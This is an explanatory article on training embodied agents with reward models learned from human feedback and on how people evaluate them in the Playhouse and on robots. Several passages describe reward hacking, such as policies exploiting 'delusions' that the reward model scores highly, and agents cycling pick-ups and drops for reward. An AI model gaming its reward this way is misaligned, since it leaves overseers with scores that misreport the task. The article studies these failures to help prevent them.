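# Reward models learned from human feedback for embodied agents, and how people judge whether the agents improve

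## Embodied agents, learned rewards and the two uses of human judgement

An embodied agent is an artificial system that perceives and acts through a body, either a robot or an avatar in a simulated world. Its actions change its surroundings, and it must then act in those changed surroundings. *SIMA 2* (SIMA Team, Google DeepMind, 2025) presents an agent that plays commercial video games from the on-screen image, using a virtual keyboard and mouse. One way to improve such agents is to collect people's judgements of their behaviour, fit a model that predicts those judgements, and train the agents to score well on the model. Researchers then ask people to judge whether the agents have improved.

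Suppose someone tells an agent, "put a cup down near you". The agent has to find a cup, walk to it, pick it up, choose a spot and let go. The agent's policy is the learned rule that maps its observations to actions. In practice the policy is a neural network. Given everything the agent has seen and heard up to time $t$, written $o_{\le t}$, the network assigns each possible action $a$ a probability $\pi(a \mid o_{\le t})$, and the agent draws its next action from that distribution.

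Behavioural cloning (BC) trains a policy to copy people. Researchers record people carrying out tasks and adjust the network to give a high probability to whatever the person did at each moment, by maximising the sum of $\ln \pi(a_t \mid o_{\le t})$ over the recordings. A weakness of this method is that every moment counts equally in the sum. DeepMind's Interactive Agents Team noted in *Evaluating Multimodal Interactive Agents* (2022) that doing nothing for an instant counts as much as closing the hand on an object, although the whole task may depend on the grasp.

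Reinforcement learning (RL) works by trial and error. The agent acts and receives a number called the reward, and an algorithm makes the actions that led to high reward more likely. In Go or StarCraft, the reward is easy to obtain because the rules determine who won. Household tasks have no such rules for determining, for example, whether a cup is near enough.

### Why a program cannot score the cup

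A programmer might reward the agent when the cup is less than one metre from its avatar. If the program measures this distance when the avatar lets go of the cup, every release passes, because an avatar can only let go of a cup within arm's reach. The agent is rewarded even if the cup then rolls under the sofa. If the program measures at the end of the episode instead, an agent that puts the cup down properly and then walks off to its next job fails. The one-metre threshold is a guess, since "near" means different distances on a crowded table and in an empty room. The program might also have to accept the floor, a stool or a shelf as places for the cup, and it would have to recognise "leave that mug by your feet" as much the same request.

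*Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Interactive Agents Team, 2022) opens its argument for learned rewards with nearly this example, and adds that the score must also ignore irrelevant details such as the cup's colour. DeepMind's *Building interactive agents in video game worlds* (2022), a public account of the same work, gives another example. An agent told to put a ball close to a box could put it inside the box, which is arguably as close as a ball can get but probably not what the speaker wanted.

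These problems occur in practice, even with tests much simpler than the cup. *Creating Multimodal Interactive Agents with Imitation and Self-Supervised Learning* (2021) used programmed checks for tasks such as lifting, counting and naming colours. The checks had to specify how high an object must rise to count as lifted (and what to do if the object is a table), and whether to accept "cyan" or "sky blue" when the expected answer is "blue". Later corrections to the counting check changed the measured score by up to 30%, with no change in the agent.

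Sometimes even the speaker's intention does not settle whether an instruction was carried out. In a recording described in *Imitating Interactive Intelligence* (2020), one player looked at a red toy aeroplane and asked the other to lift the object next to the magenta table. The second player found a blue keyboard there and lifted it. The researchers reasonably counted this as a success, but a program that checked whether the aeroplane had been lifted would have scored it as a failure.

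Programmed rewards still work for some tasks. The SIMA Team used them where a simulator exposes the exact position of objects or a game prints a message on the screen, and used human raters for tasks that were hard to capture in code. A rater is a person who judges behaviour, live or from a recording. Raters can judge the cup task without a definition of "near", but they cannot watch every attempt that an agent makes during reinforcement learning. Researchers therefore have people judge a sample of attempts and use those judgements to train a reward model, a network that gives the remaining attempts a numerical score.

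### The Playhouse

Much of the evidence on this method comes from the Playhouse, DeepMind's simulated 3D house. Each episode has a new arrangement of rooms, furniture, toys and household objects. Two players each control an avatar that can walk, grasp things and send typed messages. The setter gives an instruction or asks a question, and the solver carries it out or answers.

Setters often work from a loose prompt, such as "Ask the other player to position something relative to something else", and improvise an instruction from what they see in the house. That prompt could produce the cup instruction or many others. For the 2021 agent, pairs of people recorded almost three years of play in five-minute episodes. The setters produced 778,808 distinct instructions, too many to write a check for each.

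The Playhouse is a simplified environment with no motors that wear out and no real objects, and its players sit at computers. But the SIMA Team still trained agents in it in 2025, and also used the setter-and-solver arrangement to collect some of its recordings from commercial games.

### From imitation to a new agent

The Interactive Agents Team's 2022 method runs in this order:

1. People play both roles, and the team trains a policy by behavioural cloning on the recordings.
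2. People play setter while the cloned agent plays solver. Raters then watch recordings and mark the moments at which the solver made progress or went backwards. With the cup, picking it up would earn a positive mark, and picking up a book instead would earn a negative one.
3. The team fits a reward model to the marks. Its version, the inter-temporal Bradley–Terry (IBT) model, learns which of two moments in the same episode a rater thought better.
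4. Reinforcement learning trains the cloned agent to raise the reward model's score, while some behavioural cloning continues alongside. The result is the BC+RL agent.
5. People play setter with the BC+RL agent and report whether it succeeded. This is live evaluation.

After the last step, the team can collect marks on the new agent and repeat the process, as it did for the tower-building task.

Training begins with imitation, rather than human judgement, because an untrained agent fails nearly every time, and a rater who answers "failed" nearly every time gives the algorithm almost no information. *Imitating Interactive Intelligence* expresses this as a bound: the information that a verdict $Y$ carries about behaviour $B$ cannot exceed the entropy of the verdict, $I(B;Y) \le H(Y)$. A yes-or-no verdict can carry up to one bit if the agent succeeds half the time, but only up to about 0.011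 bits if it succeeds once in a thousand trials, and a person then has to watch roughly a thousand trials to see one success. Asking which of two failures was less bad partly avoids this problem, but the team still expected progress to stall early.

Physical robots can go through a similar cycle. In *CLIFT*, Chen, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) first trained a humanoid robot by imitation, then had one expert compare 100 pairs of recorded attempts and used the comparisons to help fit a reward model. They had access only to a company's fine-tuning service, which rules out standard reinforcement learning, so they used the reward model to label stretches of the robot's own attempts as good or bad and fine-tuned on the labelled data. After two rounds, the robot's success rate at passing a plate from one hand to the other and setting it down had risen from 53% to 96% over 100 trials.

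### Judgements that train and judgements that test

People judge the agents at two stages. Raters mark the cloned agent, and their marks train the reward model, which shapes what the next agent learns. Setters then judge the resulting BC+RL agent to test how well it performs.

The first set cannot replace the second, because it concerns a different agent. The Interactive Agents Team describes reward models of this kind as local, meaning that their scores are useful only near the behaviour that people have already judged. Reinforcement learning is then used to move the agent away from that behaviour. If the new agent finds a way of putting down cups that the cloned agent never tried, no rater has marked anything like it and the reward model's score for it is an extrapolation, so people have to judge the new behaviour themselves.

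Researchers do not always keep the two uses apart. The SIMA Team collected success ratings and side-by-side comparisons both to evaluate agents and to calibrate reward models. Chen and colleagues counted successes in a batch of trials and then trained the next policy on the same batch. That seems fine as long as researchers treat the count as evidence only about the policy that produced the trials, not about the next one. Reusing human judgements is understandable given their expense. Wan, Yue and colleagues (2026) surveyed roughly 150 methods for scoring robot behaviour in *No Free Checker* and concluded that human verdicts come closest to the intended task but are expensive to collect, which is also why researchers train cheaper scorers on them.

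### Three questions that are easy to confuse

"The reward model works" can mean at least three things.

It can mean that the reward model agrees with people. Researchers can check this on recordings, before anyone trains a new agent, by counting how often the model ranks pairs of behaviours in the same order as human judges. The result depends a good deal on the recordings. In the position paper *Good Embodied Reward Models Need Bad Behavior Data*, Tian, Wu and Bajcsy (2026) found that existing reward models ordered 72% to 77% of pairs correctly on simple pick-and-place tasks, but that accuracy fell close to chance as tasks became more complex.

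Improvement can mean that the agent earns more modelled reward, measured as the average score per episode over the course of training. In the Playhouse, the BC+RL agent's score rose throughout training, and it rose about as much on episodes that the team had kept out of training. So the agent had not just memorised particular instructions. But the same reward model scored both sets of episodes. If that model scores "near" incorrectly, the agent learns the same error and its score still rises. The agent may even find behaviour that scores well without following the instruction, which is called reward hacking.

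It can also mean that people find the agent better. In the Playhouse, setters reported success more often with the BC+RL agent than with the agent trained by imitation alone. The other two results did not guarantee this, because a reward model can rank old recordings well and still give bad guidance on new behaviour, and a rising curve shows only that the training algorithm increased the reward it was optimising. Wan and colleagues similarly treat agreement with human labels and the performance of the resulting policy as separate tests of a scorer.

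Human judgements are harder to collect for embodied agents than for agents that only write text. A language model can answer the same prompt twice, and a reader can compare the two answers. An embodied agent's behaviour unfolds over time. In five minutes it may fetch the wrong cup, notice the mistake, fetch the right one and knock over a lamp, and a rater has to reduce all of this to one judgement. Two episodes also rarely start from the same conditions. The Interactive Agents Team found open-ended Playhouse episodes hard to compare because the house, the conversation and the tasks all differed, and it pointed out that long interactions diverge even from identical starts.

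*From Rollout to Reset* (2026), a paper on automating scene resets, notes that in the standard real-robot benchmarks a person still prepares the scene before every trial. In *ScaleEvals*, Sandhu, Sick and colleagues (2026) measured their own manual baseline at 14.8 trials an hour, with four hours of human work for every 100 trials. Samples are therefore usually small. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) reports that researchers who compare policies for robot manipulation typically run only 20 to 30 real trials. If a policy succeeds in 15 trials out of 25, its success rate is 60% with a standard error of about 10 percentage points, so another policy that scores 70% on as many trials may be no better.

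## Turning human judgements into a reward and training an agent on it

The methods below treat human judgements mainly as rankings, even where the rater draws a curve or clicks on a video, and train the reward model to output numbers that fit those rankings. It would be more direct to have people score behaviour, say from 0 to 10, and train the model to predict the scores. But one rater's 6 may be another rater's 8, so the model would have to account for these differences in scale as well as learn the task. People also find it easier to say which of two things is better than to give each a score.

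### Choosing between two clips

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) set a pattern that much later work follows. Its agents controlled simulated robots and played Atari video games. A person watched two clips of an agent's behaviour, each one or two seconds long, and chose the one in which "better things happen", or answered "tie" or "can't tell". Raters had written instructions to judge only what they saw in the clip, with priorities for each task. For Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, they were to favour movement to the right and use height only to break ties.

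The reward model gives a number $\hat r$ to each moment of behaviour, and adding these numbers over a clip $A$ gives the clip's score $R(A)$. The Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model from 1952 for ranking things by paired comparison, turns the difference between two scores into the probability that a person prefers one clip to the other:

$$P(A \succ B)=\frac{e^{R(A)}}{e^{R(A)}+e^{R(B)}}=\sigma\big(R(A)-R(B)\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

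If two clips have equal scores, the model gives each a 50% chance of winning the comparison. A lead of 1 raises a clip's chance to 73%, and a lead of 3 raises it to 95%. Elo ratings in chess work similarly. Only the difference between scores matters, so adding 5 to every clip's score changes no prediction. A single score therefore means nothing on its own, and Christiano and colleagues rescaled the learned rewards before training an agent on them.

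They fitted the reward model by minimising the sum of $-\ln P$ over the comparisons, where $P$ is the probability the model gives to the rater's choice. If the model scores clip A one point above clip B, the comparison adds 0.31 to the loss when the rater chose A and 1.31 when the rater chose B. In the second case, training pushes B's score up and A's down. They counted a tie as half a choice for each clip and discarded "can't tell" answers.

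Raters sometimes click on the wrong clip, even when the right choice is obvious. Christiano and colleagues allowed for this by assuming that 10% of answers are random, so the model never assigns either answer less than a 5% chance. A wrong click therefore adds at most 3.0 to the loss. Without this assumption, the loss from a wrong click grows with the gap between the two scores, so a few wrong clicks on obvious pairs could seriously distort the model.

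For the simulated robots, 700 comparisons were enough to train agents that performed nearly as well as those trained on the tasks' built-in rewards. Results on Atari were more mixed, with 5,500 comparisons per game. The agent that learned Q*bert from human comparisons never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing. Raters took three to five seconds per comparison on average, so these experiments required between half an hour and five hours of human time. Each result with real raters comes from a single training run. The team also taught Hopper to do backflips, a behaviour with no built-in reward, using 900 comparisons in less than an hour.

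The researchers used comparisons mainly because, in their experience, people give them more consistently than scores. They tested this choice with exact scores from the simulator instead of human ones, so the test does not measure how consistent people are. Learning from comparisons still worked much better on the simulated robots, probably because rewards there vary widely in size and are hard for a network to predict. On Atari, neither approach was consistently better.

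Longer clips gave the reward model more information per clip but less per frame. With very short clips, raters spent most of their time working out what was going on. The team chose the shortest length at which judging time grew in proportion to clip length. That length suits a running robot, because two seconds of running are enough to show whether it is moving well, and differences in starting position hardly matter.

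People also had to keep judging while the agent trained. When the team collected all its comparisons at the start, the Pong agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, which led to endless rallies. The reward model had learned only part of the task from the early clips. Because new judgements keep coming in during training, the reward for old behaviour keeps changing. Wan and colleagues describe a later method, PEBBLE, that rescores the agent's stored experience whenever the reward model changes, which reduces the number of human labels it needs.

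### Drawing a progress curve over a video

It is hard to tell from two seconds of a robot arm moving towards a block whether the arm will stack it. In *Scaling data-driven robotics with reward sketching and batch reinforcement learning*, Cabi, Gómez Colmenarejo and colleagues (2019) asked people to judge every frame of an episode, using a method called reward sketching. An annotator moves through the video and draws a curve between 0 and 1 that shows how close the robot is to completing the task. A green band at the top is reserved for frames in which the robot has achieved the goal. If the arm drops the block, the annotator lowers the curve. One person can annotate hundreds of frames a minute this way.

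The curves look like scores, but the team did not train its reward model to reproduce them. Annotators agreed well on which moments of an episode were better than others, and often disagreed on the overall scale. The team therefore used the curves to rank frames within an episode. If the annotator drew frame $q$ more than 0.2 above frame $t$, the reward model $r$ had to score $q$ at least 0.1 above $t$, or pay the difference as a loss:

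$$L_{\text{rank}}=\max\{0,\; r(x_t)-r(x_q)+0.1\}.$$

If one annotator's curve puts two frames at 0.3 and 0.6 and another's puts them at 0.2 and 0.8, both curves require the reward model to score the second frame higher by the same minimum margin. A model that scores the frames 0.50 and 0.55 has them in the right order but too close together, so its loss is 0.05 with either curve.

Another loss term, for success, pushes scores to at least 0.9 on frames that the annotator drew above 0.85, and to at most 0.7 on frames drawn below that level. It has ten times the weight of the ranking term. It also gives the reward a fixed point, which Bradley–Terry scores lack, since a value above 0.9 is supposed to mean that the robot has finished.

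Cabi and colleagues sketched 894 episodes for lifting a green block, 1,201 for stacking it on a red one and 585 for lifting a cloth. Each reward model then scored a much larger store of recordings (37,900 episodes for the blocks), and the team trained policies on the scored recordings without running the robot. Much of this material came from other tasks or from a script that moved the arm at random. It was essential, because policies trained only on episodes of the target task failed in nearly every trial. With the full store, the robot lifted the block in 80% of trials under normal conditions and stacked it in 60%, although each figure comes from only ten starting positions.

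Early policies often exploited what the team called delusions, undesired behaviours that the reward model scored highly. An annotator then sketched some of the episodes showing these behaviours, and the team retrained both the reward model and the policy. The reward model's predictions usually became satisfactory after two or three rounds. In a separate experiment on inserting a USB key, a person kept adding sketches while the policy learned. With 100 sketched demonstrations and about 65 further sketches, the robot reached a success rate of more than 80% within eight hours.

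Sketching works only if people can reliably compare two moments in the same recording. It suits most object-handling tasks, but Cabi and colleagues expected it to be hard for tasks in which speed matters and for cyclical tasks such as walking, where one stride is no closer to the goal than the one before.

Numerical progress is also slow to annotate. In *Grana* (2026), a study with 12 annotators and 100 robot recordings, assigning progress values directly took 2.6 minutes per minute of video, and 76% of the annotations were acceptable. When the annotators instead did the simpler task of marking subtasks and the quality of the robot's actions, they took 1.5 minutes, and 90% of the annotations were acceptable.

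### Marking progress and regression

Comparing clips and drawing curves are both awkward in the Playhouse. A curve from 0 to 1 is suited to a single goal, but a setter there may give several instructions in five minutes. Whole episodes differ too much to compare, and the Interactive Agents Team likened them to apples and oranges. The team therefore decided to compare moments within one episode, where the house and the instruction stay the same.

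Raters watched a recording from the solver's viewpoint, with the dialogue beside it, and scanned back and forth with the mouse. They placed positive marks where the solver completed an instruction or made progress towards completing it, and negative marks where it made a clear mistake or did something irrelevant. The guidance gave the example instruction "put the orange duck on the shelf in the bedroom". Picking up the duck, entering the bedroom and placing the duck on the shelf were positive, while picking up something else, wandering into another room and knocking things over were negative.

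Raters also marked each thing the solver said as positive or negative. If the setter asked for "the ball", raters gave a positive mark when the solver asked whether that meant the white one or the red one, and a negative mark when it replied "Three beds".

The team collected 5,104,000 marks over 364,690 five-minute episodes, about 14 per episode. On average 1.2 raters marked each episode, so the reward model was usually trained on only one person's opinion of it. The recordings included episodes with an agent as solver, episodes with pairs of people, who mostly did things right, and episodes in which a second person took over the agent's avatar when it was failing. The takeovers were useful because they showed a mistake and its correction in the same setting.

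### The inter-temporal Bradley–Terry loss

The IBT reward model reads everything the solver has seen and heard up to time $t$ and gives it a single number, the utility $U(x_{\le t})$. Training takes pairs of times from one episode, $t_1$ before $t_2$, with utilities $u_1$ and $u_2$. The loss depends on the marks that lie between them:

$$L(t_1,t_2)=\begin{cases}-\ln\sigma(u_2-u_1) & \text{if all the marks are positive}\\ -\ln\sigma(u_1-u_2) & \text{if all the marks are negative}\\ C\,(u_2-u_1)^2 & \text{if there are no marks.}\end{cases}$$

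If the interval contains both positive and negative marks, the algorithm skips the pair. A positive mark works like a vote for the later moment in a Bradley–Terry comparison, and a negative mark works like a vote for the earlier one. The last line keeps the utility steady while nothing noteworthy happens, and the constant $C$ sets the strength of this effect.

This version comes from the pseudocode in the paper's appendix. The equation in the main text omits the minus sign and swaps the two utilities. Minimising it would still move the utilities in the right direction, but the loss would keep falling however far apart they were, so the team presumably ran the pseudocode version.

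Suppose an agent given the earlier cup instruction stands at the door, walks to a cup, picks it up and then drops it in the wrong place. A rater marks the pick-up as positive and the drop as negative, and the reward model gives the four moments utilities of 0.2, 0.2, 1.5 and 0.7.

| What happens | Mark | Utility before and after | Loss for the reward model | Reward for the agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
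| Walks to the cup | None | 0.2, 0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| Picks it up | Positive | 0.2, 1.5 | 0.241 | +1.3 |
| Drops it in the wrong place | Negative | 1.5, 0.7 | 0.371 | −0.8 |

For the pick-up, the utilities differ by 1.3 and the loss is $-\ln\sigma(1.3)=0.241$. For the drop, they differ by 0.8 and the loss is $-\ln\sigma(0.8)=0.371$. If the model had assigned equal utilities, the loss would have been 0.693 for either mark. The team uses the last column only later, to train an agent. It lists the rewards, which are the changes in utility. They add up to 0.5, the final utility minus the first.

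The algorithm also uses pairs that are not neighbours. The interval from the door to the moment when the agent holds the cup contains only the positive mark, so it adds another 0.241. The algorithm skips the interval from the door to the end because it contains both marks and nobody has said whether the agent ended up better off than it started. The net gain of 0.5 comes from the sizes the model gave to the two steps.

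A mark shows the direction of a change in utility but not its size, so the model has to infer the size from many marks. In the simplest case, where raters mark the same kind of event many times, the loss is lowest when the model's predicted probability of a positive mark equals the share of positive marks. If 79% of the marks are positive, the best-fitting change in utility is about 1.3. The size of a reward therefore reflects how consistently raters approve of an event, which may differ from how much the event matters. A trivial step that everyone marks as progress can get a larger reward than a decisive one on which raters disagree.

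The team added artificial mistakes to the data. For about a third of the episodes, it either swapped the setter's instruction for one from another episode or replaced something the solver had said with an utterance from elsewhere. Without these mismatches, a reward model might learn that picking things up is good whatever the setter asked for, even if the instruction was to count the chairs.

The reward model has nearly the same architecture as the agent and started from the weights of the cloned agent, so it did not need the marks to learn what a cup looks like. While learning to predict the marks, it also continued training to imitate human players and match images to language. On an episode outside its training data, in which the setter wanted a row of yellow fruit, the model gave positive rewards when the agent picked up yellow fruit and a negative one when it grabbed a red fruit. It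 also gave negative rewards for wrong answers to a question, but these were less negative for plausible answers than for incoherent ones. These selected examples illustrate what the model had learned but do not show how often it was right.

The team also tried a more direct approach, an autoregressive model that predicted at each time step whether a rater would leave a positive mark, a negative mark or none. During reinforcement learning, the agent received the predicted mark as a reward of 1, −1 or 0. This agent did better than the cloned agent but significantly worse than the one trained with the IBT model.

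The paper does not explain the difference. One plausible reason is that the autoregressive model has to predict the exact moment of a click, while the IBT model only has to put times on either side of it in the right order. Raters leave about 14 marks in five minutes, and whether someone clicks just as the hand closes on a cup or a moment later is largely accidental.

### Training the agent with a recorded setter

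Once the reward model exists, the agent needs instructions to practise on. Reinforcement learning takes far too many attempts for live setters to provide them, so the Interactive Agents Team mostly used setter replay. The team took an episode from its recordings, rebuilt the same house, and replayed the human setter's movements and words step by step while the agent acted freely as solver.

The recorded setter cannot react to the agent. If the agent asks which ball the setter meant, it gets no answer unless the original solver asked the same question, even though asking it counts as progress under the raters' guidance. The agent also practises only on instructions that someone has already given.

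As an alternative, the team trained agents to play the setter by imitating people. Solvers trained with these setters did about as well as the other solvers when interacting with people, but worse on recorded scenarios with difficult instructions.

At each step the agent's reward is the change in utility,

$$r_t=U(x_{t+1})-U(x_t).$$

Over a whole episode these changes add up to $U(x_T)-U(x_0)$, as in the cup example. This removes the reward for some kinds of cheating. An agent that keeps picking up and dropping the same cup gains reward on each pick-up and loses it on each drop, so it gets no net reward from a cycle if the utility returns to its earlier value. This doesn't always work, because the utility depends on the whole history and may not return to exactly the same value.

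Reinforcement learning usually also discounts later rewards. The team used a discount factor of 0.96, so a reward $k$ steps ahead counts for $0.96^k$ of its value, which is half at 17 steps and 13% at 50. Suppose the agent gains 1.3 by grabbing a cup in a way that will make it drop the cup 50 steps later and lose 1.3. The two cancel out over the episode, but at the moment of the grab the discounted total is about +1.1. The agent can still learn to avoid the drop when it is imminent, because the loss then counts in full, but it has much less incentive to choose a better grip.

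Half of each training batch comes from recordings of people playing together and is used for cloning, which continues alongside reinforcement learning. The other half comes from setter replay. Cloning discourages the agent from drifting into behaviour that scores well but that no person would produce.

The team weighted the cloning loss at 1 and the reinforcement learning loss at 0.5 for movement, and at 5 and 0.1 for speech. The losses differ in size, so the weights do not directly measure influence, but speech clearly stayed much closer to imitation. The team found that it had to penalise departures from the cloned policy only for the decision of when to speak. This may help explain why the agent improved more at physical tasks than at answering questions, although the paper does not make that connection.

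### Short-sighted agents

The team worried that its method could produce myopic agents. Raters tend to mark what is easy to judge immediately, and the loss weights every mark equally. If raters have often marked some action as a regression, the agent may avoid it even when it is the only way to reach the goal.

Suppose the setter wants the orange duck on the bedroom shelf and the duck is in the kitchen. The guidance lists wandering into a room other than the bedroom as a negative event. A rater who knows where the duck is will see the trip to the kitchen as progress, but one who does not, or who follows the list too literally, may mark it as a mistake. With enough such marks, the agent would learn to stay in the bedroom. The discount factor adds to the problem, because a reward for eventually placing the duck counts for little when the agent has to leave the bedroom.

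As a remedy, the team suggests collecting judgements over longer interactions. But one verdict on five minutes of behaviour gives the reward model much less to learn from than 14 marks do, and it does not show which action deserved the credit.

It is unclear how serious the problem is, because the team did not test for it separately. The tower-building task provides some indirect evidence. The team collected 55,000 episodes of the cloned agent building towers, trained a reward model and a new agent, then collected another 66,000 episodes with the new agent and repeated the process. Raters judged each new agent better than the last. Building a tower takes several steps in the right order, so the agents can evidently carry out such a sequence. But each block placed on another is visible progress, and building a tower seldom requires a step that looks wrong.

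### Comparing whole attempts on several criteria

Torne, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, went back to comparing whole attempts. This is feasible here because every attempt has the same goal, such as moving a piece of toast from a tray to a plate. But reasonable raters may disagree about which attempt is better. For example, one robot arm may pick up the toast with its gripper, which is unhygienic, while another uses the spatula but drops the toast. Such disagreements make the reward model's training data noisy.

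In Freeform Preference Learning, raters watch recordings of two attempts side by side. For each criterion, written in ordinary language, such as speed, hygiene or quality of plating, they pick the better attempt or call the two equal. For the toast task, the raters chose the criteria themselves. They compared 295 pairs of attempts and made about 1,477 judgements under 41 labels, many of them near-synonyms. For setting a table, folding shorts and putting a cube into a bowl, the researchers fixed the criteria in advance, so the feedback on those tasks was not fully freeform.

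The reward model is a pretrained network for images and text. Given the recording and a question that names a criterion $l$, it returns a score $r(\tau\mid l)$ for the attempt $\tau$. Training applies the Bradley–Terry loss to each criterion separately and adds up the results:

$$L=-\sum_k \ln\sigma\big(r(\tau_k^{+}\mid l_k)-r(\tau_k^{-}\mid l_k)\big),$$

where $\tau_k^{+}$ is the attempt that the rater preferred on criterion $l_k$ and $\tau_k^{-}$ the other. If the rater preferred the spatula attempt for hygiene and the gripper attempt for plating, the two judgements no longer conflict. Because the criterion enters as text, one model can serve raters who write "fast" and raters who write "speed". The team dropped judgements of equality, which Christiano and colleagues had counted as half a vote for each side.

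The model sums its scores over time to get the score for an attempt, so it also indicates when the robot did well. In one recording of a robot setting a table, the scores changed as the robot placed each item. A reward model trained on overall preferences instead produced a large spike near the end, when nothing important was happening. This is only one recording, but it shows that when people judge whole attempts, it is hard to work out which moments led to their judgements.

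Torne and colleagues trained the policy with a form of imitation. They scored every stored attempt on every criterion, put the scores in the policy's text prompt, and trained the policy to reproduce the recorded actions. A prompt for the toast task might include "speed: 0.5" and "hygiene: -2.1", with each score relative to the average attempt. The policy learns from bad attempts as well as good ones because the scores in the prompt mark which attempts are bad. When the robot runs, the researchers put high scores in the prompt. Chen and colleagues used similar reasoning when they labelled good and bad stretches for their humanoid robot.

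The researchers compared the freeform method with ordinary imitation and with policies trained on a single overall preference. For one version of the single-preference policies, they collected about as many labels as for the freeform method, to check whether any advantage came merely from having more data. On folding, they collected somewhat fewer because of the cost. The table gives success rates over 20 trials per method and task.

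| Training | Setting a table | Plating toast | Folding shorts | Cube into the requested bowl | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | 68% | 15% | 10% | 33% | 31% |
| Cloning plus successful robot attempts | 65% | 30% | 25% | 29% | 37% |
| One overall preference, as many pairs | 64% | 0% | 25% | 43% | 33% |
| One overall preference, about as many labels | 77% | 10% | 30% | 19% | 34% |
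| Freeform preferences | 94% | 70% | 55% | 81% | 75% |

The average gain over the next-best method is 38 percentage points. The cube task inflates this gain a little because it has three bowls, and only the freeform policy can be directed to the right one through its scores. The other methods do little better than chance. Without that task, the freeform policy still averages 73%, against about 40% for the next-best method. Standard errors are around 10 points, so the advantage on toast is clear, but the advantage on folding is less certain.

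Results from simulated tasks are less clear about why the method works. When a robot arm had to place two objects in the right containers in the right order, the freeform policy succeeded 84% of the time and the policy trained on a matching number of overall preferences 79%, a difference well within the error. Another policy used the same multi-criterion reward model, but the researchers averaged its scores into one number to weight the imitation. It succeeded only 18% of the time. Because that policy differed in both the averaging and the training method, the result cannot show which caused the lower success rate. It suggests that a detailed reward model is of little use if the training algorithm cannot use the detail.

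Separate criteria also let the policy combine behaviours it had never seen together. In one simulated task, the demonstrations showed a robot placing a nut on the left peg both quickly and slowly, but on the right peg only slowly. When asked for high scores on both speed and the right peg, the freeform policy placed the nut on the right peg faster than any demonstration. The policy trained on overall preferences did not improve on the demonstrated speed.

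Each label took raters a little over half as long as an overall preference, because they watched a pair of videos once and then answered several questions about it. With about five labels per pair, as in the toast task, rating a pair would still take roughly 2.7 times as long as giving one overall preference. Raters also focused on different things as the robot improved. In the early rounds of folding they mostly judged whether each fold had happened, and later they looked at wrinkles and the final alignment.

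Free-form feedback can also replace comparisons. In *ROSETTA*, a framework published in 2026, a person states a preference in ordinary language, and foundation models interpret it and write the robot's reward program, which a programmer would otherwise write by hand. The agent can then adapt to a new preference without first training a general reward model. Across 116 preferences, the agents averaged 87% success and people were satisfied 86% of the time.

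## Judging agents while they interact with people or act on a robot

The Interactive Agents Team wanted agents that could work naturally with people, so it cared most about how people judged an agent while playing with it. Its papers call this interactive evaluation. The set-up resembles the one that produced the training data, with a person as setter and the agent as solver, but the setter now also scores the agent.

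### Five minutes in the Playhouse

An evaluation runs as follows:

1. The team pairs a setter with an agent in the Playhouse for five minutes.
2. The setter gets a loose prompt, as in the recorded play, and a constraint, such as identifying objects by their location or avoiding the words "bed", "door" and "window".
3. The setter improvises an instruction or question and watches the agent respond in real time.
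4. The setter records a success or a failure. The team also measures the time from the instruction to the moment when the setter judged the task complete.
5. The setter moves on to another instruction. An episode contains 3.5 instructions on average.

The agent's score is the percentage of these interactions that setters called successful. *Evaluating Multimodal Interactive Agents* used about 2,200 episodes per agent, or roughly 7,700 verdicts and 183 hours of play. If those verdicts were independent, a score of 89% would have a standard error of about 0.4 percentage points. The true uncertainty is larger because scores varied between setters, and even between sessions with the same setter.

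### Results for the BC+RL agent

The BC+RL agent succeeded in 89% of its interactions. *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* reports this as 93% of the human success rate in two places and 92% in two others, which implies that people playing the solver succeeded about 96% or 97% of the time. The discrepancy may be only rounding, since a human rate just above 96% would put the ratio near 92.5%.

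The ratio makes the agent look closer to human performance than the failure rates do. The agent failed in 11% of interactions, about three times as often as people, who failed in 3% or 4%.

The team calls the improvement over the cloned agent significant, but shows the cloned agent's score only as a bar in a chart, without giving the number in the text. DeepMind describes the gap as marked for both following instructions and answering questions.

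The BC+RL agent was also faster, especially at following instructions. Discounting may have contributed, because it favours early rewards. Speed matters to the person waiting, but a simple success rate does not measure it.

### What a live setter can test

A live setter can respond to what the agent does. One prompt tells the setter to ask for an object and then hold it, which requires both players to pay attention. Another tells the setter to wait until the agent has finished one task before asking for the next. If the agent asks which ball the setter meant, the setter can answer and then judge how the agent uses the answer. The agent had little chance to practise such exchanges during reinforcement learning, when the setter was replayed, so live evaluation tests whether it can handle them.

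The setter also knows what the instruction meant. Someone who asked for a cup "near" them can see whether the cup is where they wanted it, while a rater watching a recording has to infer what they wanted from the words. Because setters invent their own instructions, they ask for things the research team didn't think to test.

Live evaluation takes a lot of human time. The team needs fresh episodes for every new agent, and each one takes a person five minutes, however fast the computers are. The agents also have to run fast enough to interact with a person in real time. The Playhouse is meant to run at 30 steps a second, but many of the team's agents ran at only about half that speed. Its best agent in the evaluation study, with 165 million parameters, was too slow for live evaluation, so the team could measure it only on recorded scenarios.

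Instructions that people choose freely may also be too easy to show which of two good agents is better. In live evaluation, solvers trained with artificial setters did as well as those trained with setter replay. They did worse only on recorded scenarios with difficult instructions. To check that difficulty was the reason, the team compared the solvers on an older set of scenarios without the difficult instructions, and the difference disappeared.

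### Easier instructions for weaker agents

The team found that setters gave somewhat easier instructions to less competent agents. This is natural, since few people would ask a partner who has just failed to lift a ball to build a tower of white objects. But it makes the agents' scores hard to compare.

Suppose setters give only two kinds of instruction: easy ones, such as lifting the only ball in the room, and hard ones, such as fetching a particular mug from another room and putting it on a shelf. The new agent is better at both. Setters notice that the old agent struggles, so 80% of the instructions they give it are easy. They are more ambitious with the new agent, so only half of its instructions are easy.

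| | Success on easy instructions | Success on hard instructions | Share of instructions that are easy | Live score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old agent | 80% | 40% | 80% | 72% |
| New agent | 90% | 60% | 50% | 75% |

The live score rises by only 3 points. If setters had given both agents an even mix of easy and hard instructions, the old agent would have scored 60% and the improvement would have been 15 points. If only 30% of the new agent's instructions had been easy, it would have scored 69%, which is lower than the old agent's live score.

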